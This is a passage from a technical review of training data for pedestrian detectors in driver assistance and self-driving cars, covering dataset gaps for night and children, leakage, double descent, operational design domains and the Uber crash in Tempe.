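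The evidence for night-time is similar. According to *NightSteps* (2026), only three of the 347 clips in the JAAD collection were filmed at night, and PIE, another pedestrian collection, has no night clips. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on night images from EuroCity Persons. Both detectors missed fewer pedestrians when trained on the full set of real night images instead of daytime images, but most of the misses remained. The miss rate fell from 20% to 14% for Pedestron, a specialised pedestrian detector, and from 19% to 16% for a recent version of YOLO, a widely used general detector.

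### Children, skin tone and posture

Detectors miss children far more often than adults, but nobody seems to have shown that this is because the training data contain too few children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found higher miss rates for children in all 24 of the best-performing methods it examined. It suggests that this could be because children are rare in the training images or because they are small and move unpredictably, but it does not test either explanation.

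In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight published detectors on 19,524 adults and 591 children in real street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. At night, they missed 63.2% of the children and 37.7% of the adults. The difference remained when the researchers repeated the comparison with fewer adults in the test set, which rules out the mix of the test data as the cause. They did not vary the training data, so the study does not test its effect. They suggest that size explains the difference, because both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes.

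At night, the four general object detectors missed 7% to 19% of adults, while the four built specially for pedestrians missed 50% to 73%. The detectors differ in both design and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to each.

*LTV-YOLO* (2026) still attributes the poor detection of young pedestrians to a scarcity of data showing them in varied conditions. It also notes that the usual datasets have no age labels, which makes the shortage hard to measure.

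*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared detection of pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. It used average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of detections that are correct. When a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count, eight detectors averaged 92.0 for lighter skin and 91.4 for darker skin. When it needed 0.75, the scores were 67.1 and 55.9. The detectors found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around people with darker skin.

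This fits the later result of Li, Chen and colleagues, who used an IoU of 0.5 and found average miss rates of 30.2% for lighter skin and 29.7% for darker skin. That difference could easily be chance. The difference in box placement is also uncertain, because Wilson and colleagues had only 100 pedestrians with darker skin in their validation set and estimated that they would need about 4,000 to confirm a gap of 5 points. Their driving data contained 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians as darker-skinned ones, but they did not vary this ratio, so scarcity is again only a suspected cause.

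Detectors sometimes miss common cases more often than rarer ones. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. The detectors missed pedestrians with straight elbows more often than those with a bent elbow, even though straight elbows were three times as common. Several of the detectors had been trained on other datasets, where the mix may differ, but straight arms are unlikely to be rare in any of them. A hidden leg also raised the miss rate more than a hidden head did. For the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, a hidden right knee raised the miss rate by 9.6 percentage points at a confidence threshold of 0.5, where the overall rate was 8.1%.

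Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer a possible explanation for why scarcity matters in only some slices. They took pretrained classifiers and varied a subgroup's share of the further training data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, keeping the total fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when this training included no images from that source.

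The distance between the two subgroups in the pretrained model's internal representation helped predict which subgroups would benefit. A subgroup's rarity in the original training and the model's initial weakness on it did not. If the model already represents older and younger patients similarly, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for pedestrian detectors, but it would explain SMIRK's success with a woman and a road worker that it had never trained on.

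### Volvo and the kangaroos

Volvo developed its Large Animal Detection system in a country where drivers hit moose about 20 times a day (World Economic Forum, 2017). *Self-driving Volvos Out-Smarted by Kangaroos* (Auto Connected Car News, 2017) reports that the company has tested its safety technology in Australia since October 2015 and sent a team to film kangaroos at the roadside. The system could cope with deer and caribou, but not with kangaroos (SiliconANGLE, 2017).

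The system had difficulty recognizing kangaroos and judging their distance. Digital Trends reports that a kangaroo has distinctly different shapes when it sits, stands and moves. ITS International explains that the system used the ground as its reference point, so a kangaroo in mid-jump seemed further away and then closer again when it landed.

This error can be large. Suppose a camera is 1.3 metres above a flat road and the system assumes that an animal's feet touch the ground. If a kangaroo is 30 metres away with its feet 0.65 metres in the air, the line from the camera through its feet meets the road at 30 × 1.3 ÷ (1.3 − 0.65) = 60 metres, so the system places the kangaroo at twice its true distance.

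Moose stay more or less level as they move, and The Drive points out that this hid the weakness during tests in Sweden. More moose would not have revealed it. More pictures of kangaroos would help the detector recognise them, but would not correct the distance error if it came from a fixed rule about the ground. A kind of object missing from the training data can expose a wrong design assumption as well as a gap in the data.

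### What the remedies achieve

*Targeted collection* is the most direct remedy when developers know which slice has too few examples. If 2% of the pedestrians in ordinary footage appear at night, collecting another 10,000 of them at random means recording 500,000 pedestrians. Driving after dark costs much less. The EuroCity experiment shows how much the right examples can help, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare driving scenarios helped more than adding random ones. Alloula and colleagues found that extra examples did not help some subgroups, which is a reason to try a small batch first.

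*Re-weighting* the loss had a modest effect when Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern tripled the weight of pedestrians with darker skin. At the strict IoU threshold of 0.75, AP rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for that group and from 59.8 to 63.4 for pedestrians with lighter skin, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 points to 5.1. A weight of ten worked less well than a weight of three. Re-weighting cannot help with a kind of object that has no examples in the training data.

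*Synthetic images* can in principle supply such examples. George and colleagues used an image generator to turn labelled daytime photographs into night scenes and kept the original boxes. Even in a convincing night scene, the generator may distort or erase a small pedestrian and leave a box around nothing, so they added a term to its loss that penalises such changes. Training on the synthetic night images cut Pedestron's miss rate from 20% to 16%, and adding a limited number of real night images cut it to 14%, the same as with the full real set. YOLO's miss rate fell less, from 19% to 18% and then to 17%, compared with 16% with the full real set.

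Training on fully simulated scenes transfers less well to real recordings. The *UnrealEvent* detector scored an AP of only 0.059 on real pedestrians (1 is perfect). All its simulated pedestrians came from a single body model with one default appearance, but that can't fully explain the score, because the detector did almost as badly on vehicles. Real recordings also differ from the simulation in noise and scene complexity. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found the same weakness in event-camera data from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, reports that such losses are common across object detection.

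Adding a little real data often closes most of the accuracy gap between detectors trained on synthetic data and those trained on real data. In *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Enhancing Egocentric Hand-Object Interaction Detection* (2026), training on synthetic images alone gave an AP 35 points lower on one dataset than training on real images. Adapting the detector with unlabelled real images reduced the gap to 12 points, and a small number of labelled ones reduced it to about 1. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) found that 400 real frames nearly closed the gap for a driving detector. Training first on synthetic data and then on the full real dataset gave better precision than training on the real data alone. Synthetic data therefore works best as a supplement to real data. It is weakest where developers need it most, for kinds of object they have no real examples of, because they then have no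 real data for adapting or testing the detector.

*Pretraining* on a large general dataset reduces the number of examples needed for the final task. Li, Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a benchmark of 798 training scenes, using a score that combines detection and the direction each object faces. Their mid-sized model scored 66.8 with the benchmark alone, 71.5 with pretraining on millions of automatically labelled examples, and 75.7 with a further stage on 600,000 human-labelled scenes. The gains are large, but most of the extra data came from the same company's cars as the benchmark, on American roads, so the experiment does not show whether pretraining helps in conditions absent from all three stages.

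Training on a broader collection does not necessarily make performance more even across slices either. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern compared a detector trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, with the same design trained on driving images. At the strict IoU, the performance gap between people with lighter and darker skin was 9.5 points for the detector trained on COCO and 6.3 for the one trained on driving images.

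## When more training data brings no gain or does harm

Adding training images to a weak detector sometimes changes nothing or makes it worse. The cause is usually in the new images, which may repeat the old ones, shift the mix towards easy conditions or have wrong labels, so "too much data" means too much of one kind. Double descent is the only known effect that depends on the number of examples itself, and it occurs only under rather special conditions.

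### Frames from the same drive

Suppose a team records 200 drives and labels 500 frames from each, 100,000 in all. Frames from one drive share the weather, the streets and many of the pedestrians, so a detector that does badly on one frame tends to do badly on its neighbours. Let ρ be the correlation between the results on two frames of the same drive, m the number of frames per drive and N the total. The frames then carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

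effective number = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, the 100,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,965 independent frames (100,000 ÷ 50.9). Labelling twice as many frames from the same drives raises this number only to 1,982, while recording twice as many drives, with the same number of frames from each, raises it to 3,929.

The formula is meant for estimates of an average, such as recall on a test set. If a detector finds 90% of pedestrians and each frame shows one, a team that treats the frames as independent will calculate a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, but the real margin is about 1.3 points. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) avoids this mistake by resampling whole drives to compute its margins.

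The formula is only a rough guide for training, and ρ depends on what the detector has to learn. A drive usually has one kind of weather, so for weather ρ is close to 1 and the team has about 200 examples, one per drive. If 2% of the drives took place in fog, the team has four examples of fog, however many frames those drives contain.

Two well-known pedestrian datasets show how misleading an image count can be. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) lists 42,782 images for Caltech, which comes from ten hours of driving in Los Angeles, but only 1,273 different people. CityPersons, from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, has about a fourteenth as many images (2,975) but about fifteen times as many different people (19,238).

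### How leakage hides over-fitting

Frames from one drive do more harm when they are in both the training and the test data, because the test results can then hide over-fitting. Suppose a detector has memorised much of its 200 drives and finds 95% of the pedestrians in them, but only 75% in new drives. If the team assigns 80% of the frames to training at random, every drive contributes about 400 training frames and 100 test frames. Almost every test frame then has a near-copy in training, so test recall is also about 95%. If the team instead trains on 160 whole drives and tests on the other 40, test recall is about 75%, 20 points below training recall.

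In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such *leakage* using Volvo's Cirrus dataset, which has seven sequences from different places. They trained a YOLO detector on five sequences, tested it on the other two and got a mean AP of 0.486. Then they replaced some training images with copies of test images. Copying 10% of the test images raised the score to 0.595, and copying all of them raised it to 0.835.

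At the 10% step, recall rose by 0.09, from 0.469 to 0.563. Perfect recall on the copied images would have added only about 0.05, so part of the gain probably came from other images in the same two sequences.

Babu and colleagues also divided KITTI, a popular driving dataset, by image number. They found 851 pairs of training and test images with identical perceptual hashes (fingerprints that barely change when an image is resized or slightly recoloured). The detector scored 0.852 without deliberate leakage, and adding it raised the score only slightly. They suggest treating such a small rise as a warning that a split already leaks. But a good detector tested on easy images would also improve only slightly, so the matching pairs are stronger evidence of leakage.

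Leakage is common outside driving too. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, found it in all seven popular image collections they examined, at rates of up to 10%. The usual defence is to group near-identical images and put each group entirely on one side of the train-test split. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) reports that, for photographs of discarded data-centre hardware, 75% of test images would have a near-duplicate in the training set under a random split, and none would under a split by group.

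Grouping images by appearance misses two different-looking pictures of the same street. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore recommends separating the sets in space and time as well. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that in Cityscapes, a collection of street images, all images from a given city are in the same split.

### Common conditions that swamp rare ones

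New drives can also do harm if nearly all of them show conditions that the detector already handles. Take a very simple detector that reduces each patch of an image to one number and reports a pedestrian when the number exceeds a threshold. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, analyse two classes of this kind. The values of one cluster around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of the other spread around +1 with a standard deviation of 1. Call them background and pedestrians. Training picks the threshold with the fewest errors overall, so the threshold depends on the mix:

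| Background : pedestrians in training | Threshold | Background reported as pedestrians | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 : 1 | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| 9 : 1 | 0.26 | 0.6% | 22.9% |

The last row applies their formula to a more lopsided mix. From the second row to the third, only the amount of background increases, and the share of pedestrians missed nearly doubles. The overall error does not reflect this, because it falls from 8.5% to 2.8% on test data with the same mix as the training data.

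Here the developers could simply lower the threshold again. Lowering it is much less effective when daytime pedestrians far outnumber night-time ones, because the weights have adapted to daylight. The harm also depends on how much the classes overlap, and the mix of training data would hardly matter if the classes were far apart.

Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on EuroCity Persons and tested it on CityPersons, where its log-average miss rate was 10.9%. They then added about 105,000 images from the web and surveillance cameras to the training data, nearly five times as many as the street images. The overall miss rate stayed at 10.9%, but it rose from 11.4% to 12.7% for small pedestrians and from 40.9% to 43.1% for heavily occluded ones.

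Training on the extra images first and on EuroCity Persons afterwards lowered the overall miss rate to 9.7%, so the images were useful. The miss rate for small pedestrians was 12.1%, still above its starting point. Differences of about a percentage point may partly be chance, but a fivefold increase in data clearly brought very little improvement when the developers simply added it to the training set.

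### Wrong labels and repeated passes

Teams often enlarge datasets with cheaper labels. If a team adds 90,000 automatic labels with 10% errors to 10,000 careful labels with 1% errors, the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to 9.1%. Random errors partly cancel out in a large set, but systematic errors do not. If the labelling model misses people behind parked cars, the new detector learns to miss them too, and test labels from the same model will hide the fault.

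*Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) describes extreme leakage in a collection of satellite images, where 93% of the validation images also appeared in training. Several published methods scored very well on it, and their outputs reproduced mistakes in the training labels. Leakage can also lower a score, as Ramos and colleagues saw where the leaked copy and the test image had different labels.

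More passes through the same images add no information either. Babu and colleagues trained for 500 passes instead of 100 in most of their runs, and their scores rose by less than 0.01. Slightly altered copies may not help much more. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that learn by removing random noise from pictures. Over-fitting began when the number of adjustable parameters reached roughly the number of distinct pictures, however many noisy copies of each picture the generator had seen. A detector has a different task, and mirroring or cropping changes an image more than noise does, but the result is a reason to count distinct scenes rather than altered copies.

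### Double descent

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found cases in which adding training examples from the same source raised the test error. They explain this using the *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that a given network and training procedure can fit with almost no training error. When the training set is much smaller or much larger than this number, a bigger network or longer training lowers the test error. When the two are about equal, the test error often peaks. As the network grows, the error therefore falls, rises to the peak and falls again, which is why the pattern is called "double descent".

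Their intuition is that at the peak essentially only one setting of the weights fits all the examples, including the mislabelled ones, and forcing the network to use it makes its predictions worse on other inputs. A much larger network has many settings that fit, and training tends to find one that fits the mislabelled examples without much harm to other predictions.

Adding examples moves the peak towards larger networks. A translation model that easily fits 4,000 sentence pairs may only just fit 18,000, and for some model sizes the larger set gave a higher test loss. The effect was milder in image classification on CIFAR-10, where four times as many images brought no improvement for some network sizes.

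The same thing happens in linear regression, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows, and there the arithmetic is simple. Take d independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1, n examples and noise of variance σ². Let B be the sum of the squared true weights. When several models fit the data exactly, choose the one with the smallest weights. The expected excess error is

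B(1 − n/d) + σ²n ÷ (d − n − 1) for n < d − 1

σ²d ÷ (n − d − 1) for n > d + 1

With d = 100, B = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the excess error is 0.76 for 50 examples, 2.6 for 90 and 0.25 for 200. The error is high at 90 because there are nearly as many examples as adjustable parameters, and someone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that more data does harm.

More training data does harm in this way only if the developers keep the network the same size, train it until it fits nearly all the training data, and have a training set close to the critical size. Wrong labels make the peak in test error higher, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes. Without added label noise, the peak is "smaller and easy to miss", according to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*.

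Ordinary precautions mostly prevent extra data from doing harm. Nakkiran and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt a network trained with optimal early stopping, though they knew of no reason why it couldn't happen. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) reports that well-chosen weight decay also eliminates the harm from extra examples. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), the double-descent peak on small datasets disappeared when the researchers kept the best version of the model from each training run.

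Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale, and they count it among the curiosities that rarely cause problems for practitioners. The published demonstrations concern classifiers, translators and generators, and nobody seems to have shown that extra examples harm a practical pedestrian detector through double descent. A team whose detector gets worse with more data should first check for bad labels or a change in the mix of data.

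### Fitting one dataset

Even a test set without leakage usually comes from the same collection as the training data. Hasan and colleagues trained pedestrian detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. The table gives log-average miss rates in percent, with the training set before the arrow and the test set after it.

| Detector | Caltech → Caltech | Caltech → CityPersons | CityPersons → CityPersons | CityPersons → Caltech |
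|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 5.0 | 43.7 | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 41.4 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 36.5 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

The greater difficulty of CityPersons explains only a small part of CSP's rise from 5.0% to 43.7%, because the same detector reaches 11.0% on CityPersons when trained there. The other 33 points come from training on Caltech, which has few people and covers a single city. Hasan and colleagues call this over-fitting to the dataset, but it is not over-fitting by the narrower definition, because CSP does well on new Caltech images. It fails only when the inputs differ in kind from its training data, which is called a *distribution shift*.

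They also blame the design of specialised pedestrian detectors, which researchers had tuned to these benchmarks. CSP and BGCNet beat the general-purpose Cascade R-CNN when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but lose to it on other datasets. The evidence from Faster R-CNN is mixed. Pedestrian-specific adjustments made it worse when it was trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech (21.1% against 17.6%) but better in the other direction (46.9% against 52.4%). A 2022 follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection*, again found that general detectors usually transfer better.

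A model's score can fall on new data for different reasons. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) showed this with ordinary photographs. Researchers had been tuning their models on the same test images for almost a decade, so the models may have been fitted to those images. Recht and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

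Recht and colleagues divide the gap between the old and new error into the effect of tuning on the old test set, a difference between the two sources of images, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one percentage point. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set went with 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If tuning explained the rest of the gap, later models, which had undergone more of it, should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues also got almost the original scores when they chose only the easiest new images. The new test was therefore probably harder, and test-set over-fitting is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

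Poh and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by testing two versions of each model on the same scenes. They studied NAVSIM, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path, in which 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a second split with almost no overlap in location between training and test scenes, trained one version of each model on each split, and compared the versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100) when trained on the new split. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

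For DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest loss, the difference was 6.9 points where a training drive from the old split had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The models had evidently memorised places. Those trained on the old split even drew roads that no camera could see, with fair accuracy.

Löwens and colleagues had earlier concluded that such memorising was unlikely. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no loss for one planner on a benchmark with partly re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the test with two other planners on recorded scenes, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Both results may be right, since the planners and scenes differ.

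Location is one example of a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the collected data but not in general. If nearly all the recorded pedestrians are beside a zebra crossing, a detector can lower its loss by responding to stripes on the road. Another thousand hours of footage from the same city strengthen its reliance on the stripes, because they still predict pedestrians there. Babu and colleagues suspect that their KITTI detector had likewise learned to associate objects with familiar backgrounds. Test images from the same streets contain the same cue, so they won't reveal the shortcut. The developers need footage from places where the cue fails.

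### What happens when developers delete data

If many images are redundant, deleting some should do little harm. Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* on labels of objects that two of a car's cameras had both recorded. They kept only the label from the more complete view and retrained a YOLO detector. In three regions of a small dataset where camera views overlap, mean AP rose from 0.66 to 0.70, from 0.64 to 0.67 and from 0.53 to 0.55. In other regions it did not change. On the much larger Argoverse 2, they removed 4.1% to 8.6% of the labels and mean AP stayed near 0.64. The small dataset has only 404 frames from ten scenes, so it is safer to conclude that the deletions did no harm than that they improved the detector.

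Deleting images according to how useful each seems is riskier. Vysogorets and colleagues compared several such methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. *Dynamic Uncertainty* keeps the images on which a trial model's confidence fluctuates most. With one network, it had arguably the best average accuracy, but by the time 10% of the images remained, it had removed some classes entirely. It removed the most images from classes that were already difficult for the model, and this hardly shows in an average over 100 classes.

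Their alternative, DRoP, first measures the error in each class on held-out data. It then gives difficult classes a larger quota of images to keep and deletes images at random within each class. This reduced the differences in accuracy between classes, even compared with training on the full dataset, though it also lowered average accuracy somewhat. A pedestrian dataset often has only one class, so developers would need to set quotas for labelled slices, such as children or night-time images.

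### Telling quantity from composition

Developers can separate the two causes by changing one at a time. To test quantity, they train the detector on a random half of the drives and then on all of them, keeping the mix of conditions and the label quality the same. This gives two points on a learning curve. If errors on new drives fall clearly in every slice, the detector had too little data, and more of the same kind will probably help. If errors rise, the training set may be near the critical size for double descent, and early stopping or a different network size should fix the problem.

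To test the effect of data composition, the team keeps the number of frames fixed and varies their sources. If 500 frames from each of 100 drives give worse results than 250 from each of 200, the training data lack variety, and labelling more frames per drive wastes money. If a new batch improves the average but makes one slice worse, the problem is the mix or the labels, and the team can re-weight the loss, train in stages or correct the labels before deleting any data.

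Both tests need held-out drives from places that the training data do not include.

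## Describing the domain in which the detector will work

Test drives in new places help only if the team knows which places and conditions matter. Developers record these in the operational design domain (ODD), but nobody can check a dataset against a description as short as "UK roads in daylight and variable weather". Engineers therefore divide the domain into attributes, such as weather, and list the permitted values of each.

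### Attributes, values, exclusions and relations

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the international standard for cars. It defines a hierarchy of operating conditions and a format for recording them that people and software can both read. It covers static conditions, such as road geometry and signs, and changing ones, such as weather, light and traffic. Like BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, it groups conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and subdivides each group. Scenery, for instance, includes zones, the drivable area and junctions. The standard has a separate term, *target operational domain*, for the conditions in which the vehicle will actually drive.

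The standard is mainly for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions, but its headings also suit a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. A short ODD for such a detector in a town might have six attributes with four values each:

| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Place | signal-controlled crossing; zebra crossing; junction without a crossing; between junctions |
| Light | daylight; low sun; night with street lamps; night without street lamps |
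| Weather | dry; light rain; heavy rain; fog |
| Pedestrian | adult on foot; child; wheelchair user; person pushing a bicycle |
| Distance | up to 10 m; 10–20 m; 20–35 m; 35–50 m |
| Share of the body hidden | none; up to 25%; 25–50%; 50–75% |

Place belongs to scenery. Light and weather belong to environmental conditions, and the last three belong to dynamic elements. Each value needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. For example, "heavy rain" might mean more than 8 mm an hour, and "fog" might mean visibility below 200 metres.

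The ODD also needs *exclusions*. Suppose this one excludes motorways, snow, speeds above 60 km/h and people who are more than 75% hidden. The first three limit where and how the car uses the system. The fourth only removes the requirement to detect mostly hidden people. They will still be on the street, so the safety case has to deal with them in some other way, perhaps by making the car pass parked vans more slowly.

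*Relations* state which values can occur together. Low sun does not occur in fog, and in this town every signal-controlled crossing has street lamps. The table allows 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and these two relations remove 512 of them. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the list of attributes and ranges the *taxonomy* of an ODD and the relations its *ontology*. They consider the ranges often quite evident, but they find the relations almost impossible to write down in advance when they depend on something as complex as weather.

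### The car's domain and the detector's domain

The table describes a street, but the detector receives only pixels, which also depend on the lens, the position of the camera and the software that prepares the image.

Aircraft engineers have an established way of deriving the domain of each part from the domain of the whole system. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, extend it to trained models. They start with the domain of the aircraft, assign part of it to a component (the model plus the software that prepares its input and processes its output), and then assign part of that to the model. At each level they list environmental parameters (such as brightness, contrast and blur where there is a camera), operational parameters (such as speed and altitude), and health parameters,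 which cover whether the system must still work with a worn part or a failed sensor.

Their example is a component that has to work during take-off, from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so the developers limit the model to altitudes of zero and above. The component's domain still includes airports below sea level, so something other than the model has to handle them. The example also contains a mistake in the speed range. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so unless someone has excluded them, the real domain extends to perhaps Mach 0.5. The developers would discover this only in operation.

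For a pedestrian detector, the most important translation is from distance to size in the image. The crossing detector that Gauerhof describes gets its images from a camera above the rear-view mirror, 1,280 pixels wide and 960 tall. Suppose the lens has a focal length equivalent to 1,300 pixels (an invented figure). Then

height in the image = 1,300 × real height ÷ distance

At a distance of 50 metres, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 44 pixels high in the image, and a child 1.1 metres tall is 29. If the software halves the image to save computing time, these heights fall to 22 and 14 pixels. The child at 50 metres is as tall in the image as an adult at 77 metres, which is well outside the domain in the table. A team that records only distances could have thousands of adults at 35–50 metres in its data and still have hardly any figures as small as the children the detector must detect.

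Other conditions have similar effects on the image that reaches the detector. Dusk and a dirty windscreen both reduce contrast, while speed and a vibrating camera mount both cause blur. A component-level description therefore needs attributes such as height in pixels, contrast and blur alongside those in the table. It can also be wider than the vehicle's domain, because developers may want the model to handle slightly more than the car requires.

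Practitioners have noticed the same gap. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving. Most of them thought the usual definition of an ODD, from the engineering body SAE, was incomplete, mainly because it leaves out the state of the vehicle, including what its sensors can do.

### Where data lie relative to the domain

Once a domain has numerical limits, engineers can sort data by where they fall relative to those limits. The categories below come from Kaakai and colleagues. The examples apply them to the pedestrian detector, whose limits are 50 metres and 60 km/h.

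| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | inside the domain | an adult 30 m away, car at 40 km/h |
| Edge case | exactly one parameter at its limit | an adult 50 m away, car at 40 km/h |
| Feasible corner case | at a corner of the domain, where limits meet | an adult 50 m away, car at 60 km/h |
| Outlier | outside the domain | any pedestrian in snow |
| Inlier | appears inside because of a data error | a pedestrian 90 m away, recorded as 27 m because software read the figure as feet |
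| Novelty | inside by every listed parameter, but outside if the list had included a missing one | a pedestrian seen through a cracked windscreen |

A data point's category depends on whether it is considered at the level of the model or of the component that contains it. In the aircraft example, a take-off at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component.

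Inliers and novelties are hard to catch because both pass a check against the written limits. A team can find inliers by auditing its records, but it cannot find novelties this way because the records may be correct and the fault is in the list of attributes. How the team compiles that list is therefore very important.

### What experts include and leave out

Most ODDs come from expert judgement, often combined with a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong and how badly. In their 2018 safety case, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton recommend extending the hazard analysis to features of the environment that can make a situation critical, such as low sun, fog and reflective surfaces. They also suggest consulting accident databases, listing unintended uses as exclusions, and writing down every assumption about the environment so that someone can check it later.

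Experts can include a condition before anyone has recorded it. For example, an engineer can list wheelchair users and fog even if no video shows a wheelchair user in fog. Experts can also exclude a condition because it is dangerous, however common it is in the data.

These specifications can leave out things the detector will encounter. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton give the hypothetical case of a firefighter. If the specification does not mention firefighters, the dataset may not contain any, and the trained detector may fail to recognise one. The test data usually follow the same specification, so they probably lack firefighters too. In the six-attribute table, a firefighter with a helmet and breathing apparatus counts as an "adult on foot". Ordinary pedestrians will provide many examples of that value, so a dataset without firefighters would still pass every check against the table.

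An omission does not always cause a failure. SMIRK's detector, for example, reliably found a road worker that it had never trained on. But only testing can show which omissions are harmless and which are dangerous, and nobody tests for what is not on the list.

Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people: seven from two suppliers, four from three carmakers, one from a research company and one from the Swedish transport authority. Their answers suggest that the process in industry is rather loose. All 13 complained that ODDs have no standard format. One described starting from a function's intended use and looking for the conditions in which that use occurs. Another started from a small ODD and widened it as the system's abilities became clearer.

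Interviewees also reported that teams often fail to document assumptions as assumptions, so developers later take them for facts. The developers who build the function often have little part in defining its context. Because there was no accepted method for arguing that an ODD is complete, teams were over-cautious, starting with a very narrow ODD and extending it in small steps. Four of the interviewees later confirmed these themes in a group session. The sample is small and weighted towards one supplier, and the interviews predate ISO 34503. The standard resolves the complaint about format, but a common list of headings can't show that a particular team has filled them in completely.

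### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Uber had limited its tests in the area to speeds of up to 45 mph, roads other than highways, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It had set no limits on lighting conditions. The software could drive only on routes that Uber had mapped, and the human operator was responsible for observing the other limits. The crash happened at a permitted speed on a mapped, dry road with street lamps, so it was within the stated domain.

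The software predicted an object's path from its class and its recent movement. It normally assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of following that lane, but it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding the record of her movement at each change. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and its design then suppressed braking for one second.

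Fortune (2019) quotes an earlier report from the investigation, which stated that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report gives a more exact explanation of the wrong prediction. The software did not classify the woman as a pedestrian, lost her track whenever her class changed, and did not include crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. The report describes these as design limitations and does not attribute the error to the training data. More images might have helped with classification, but they would not have changed how the software handled tracks or assigned goals.

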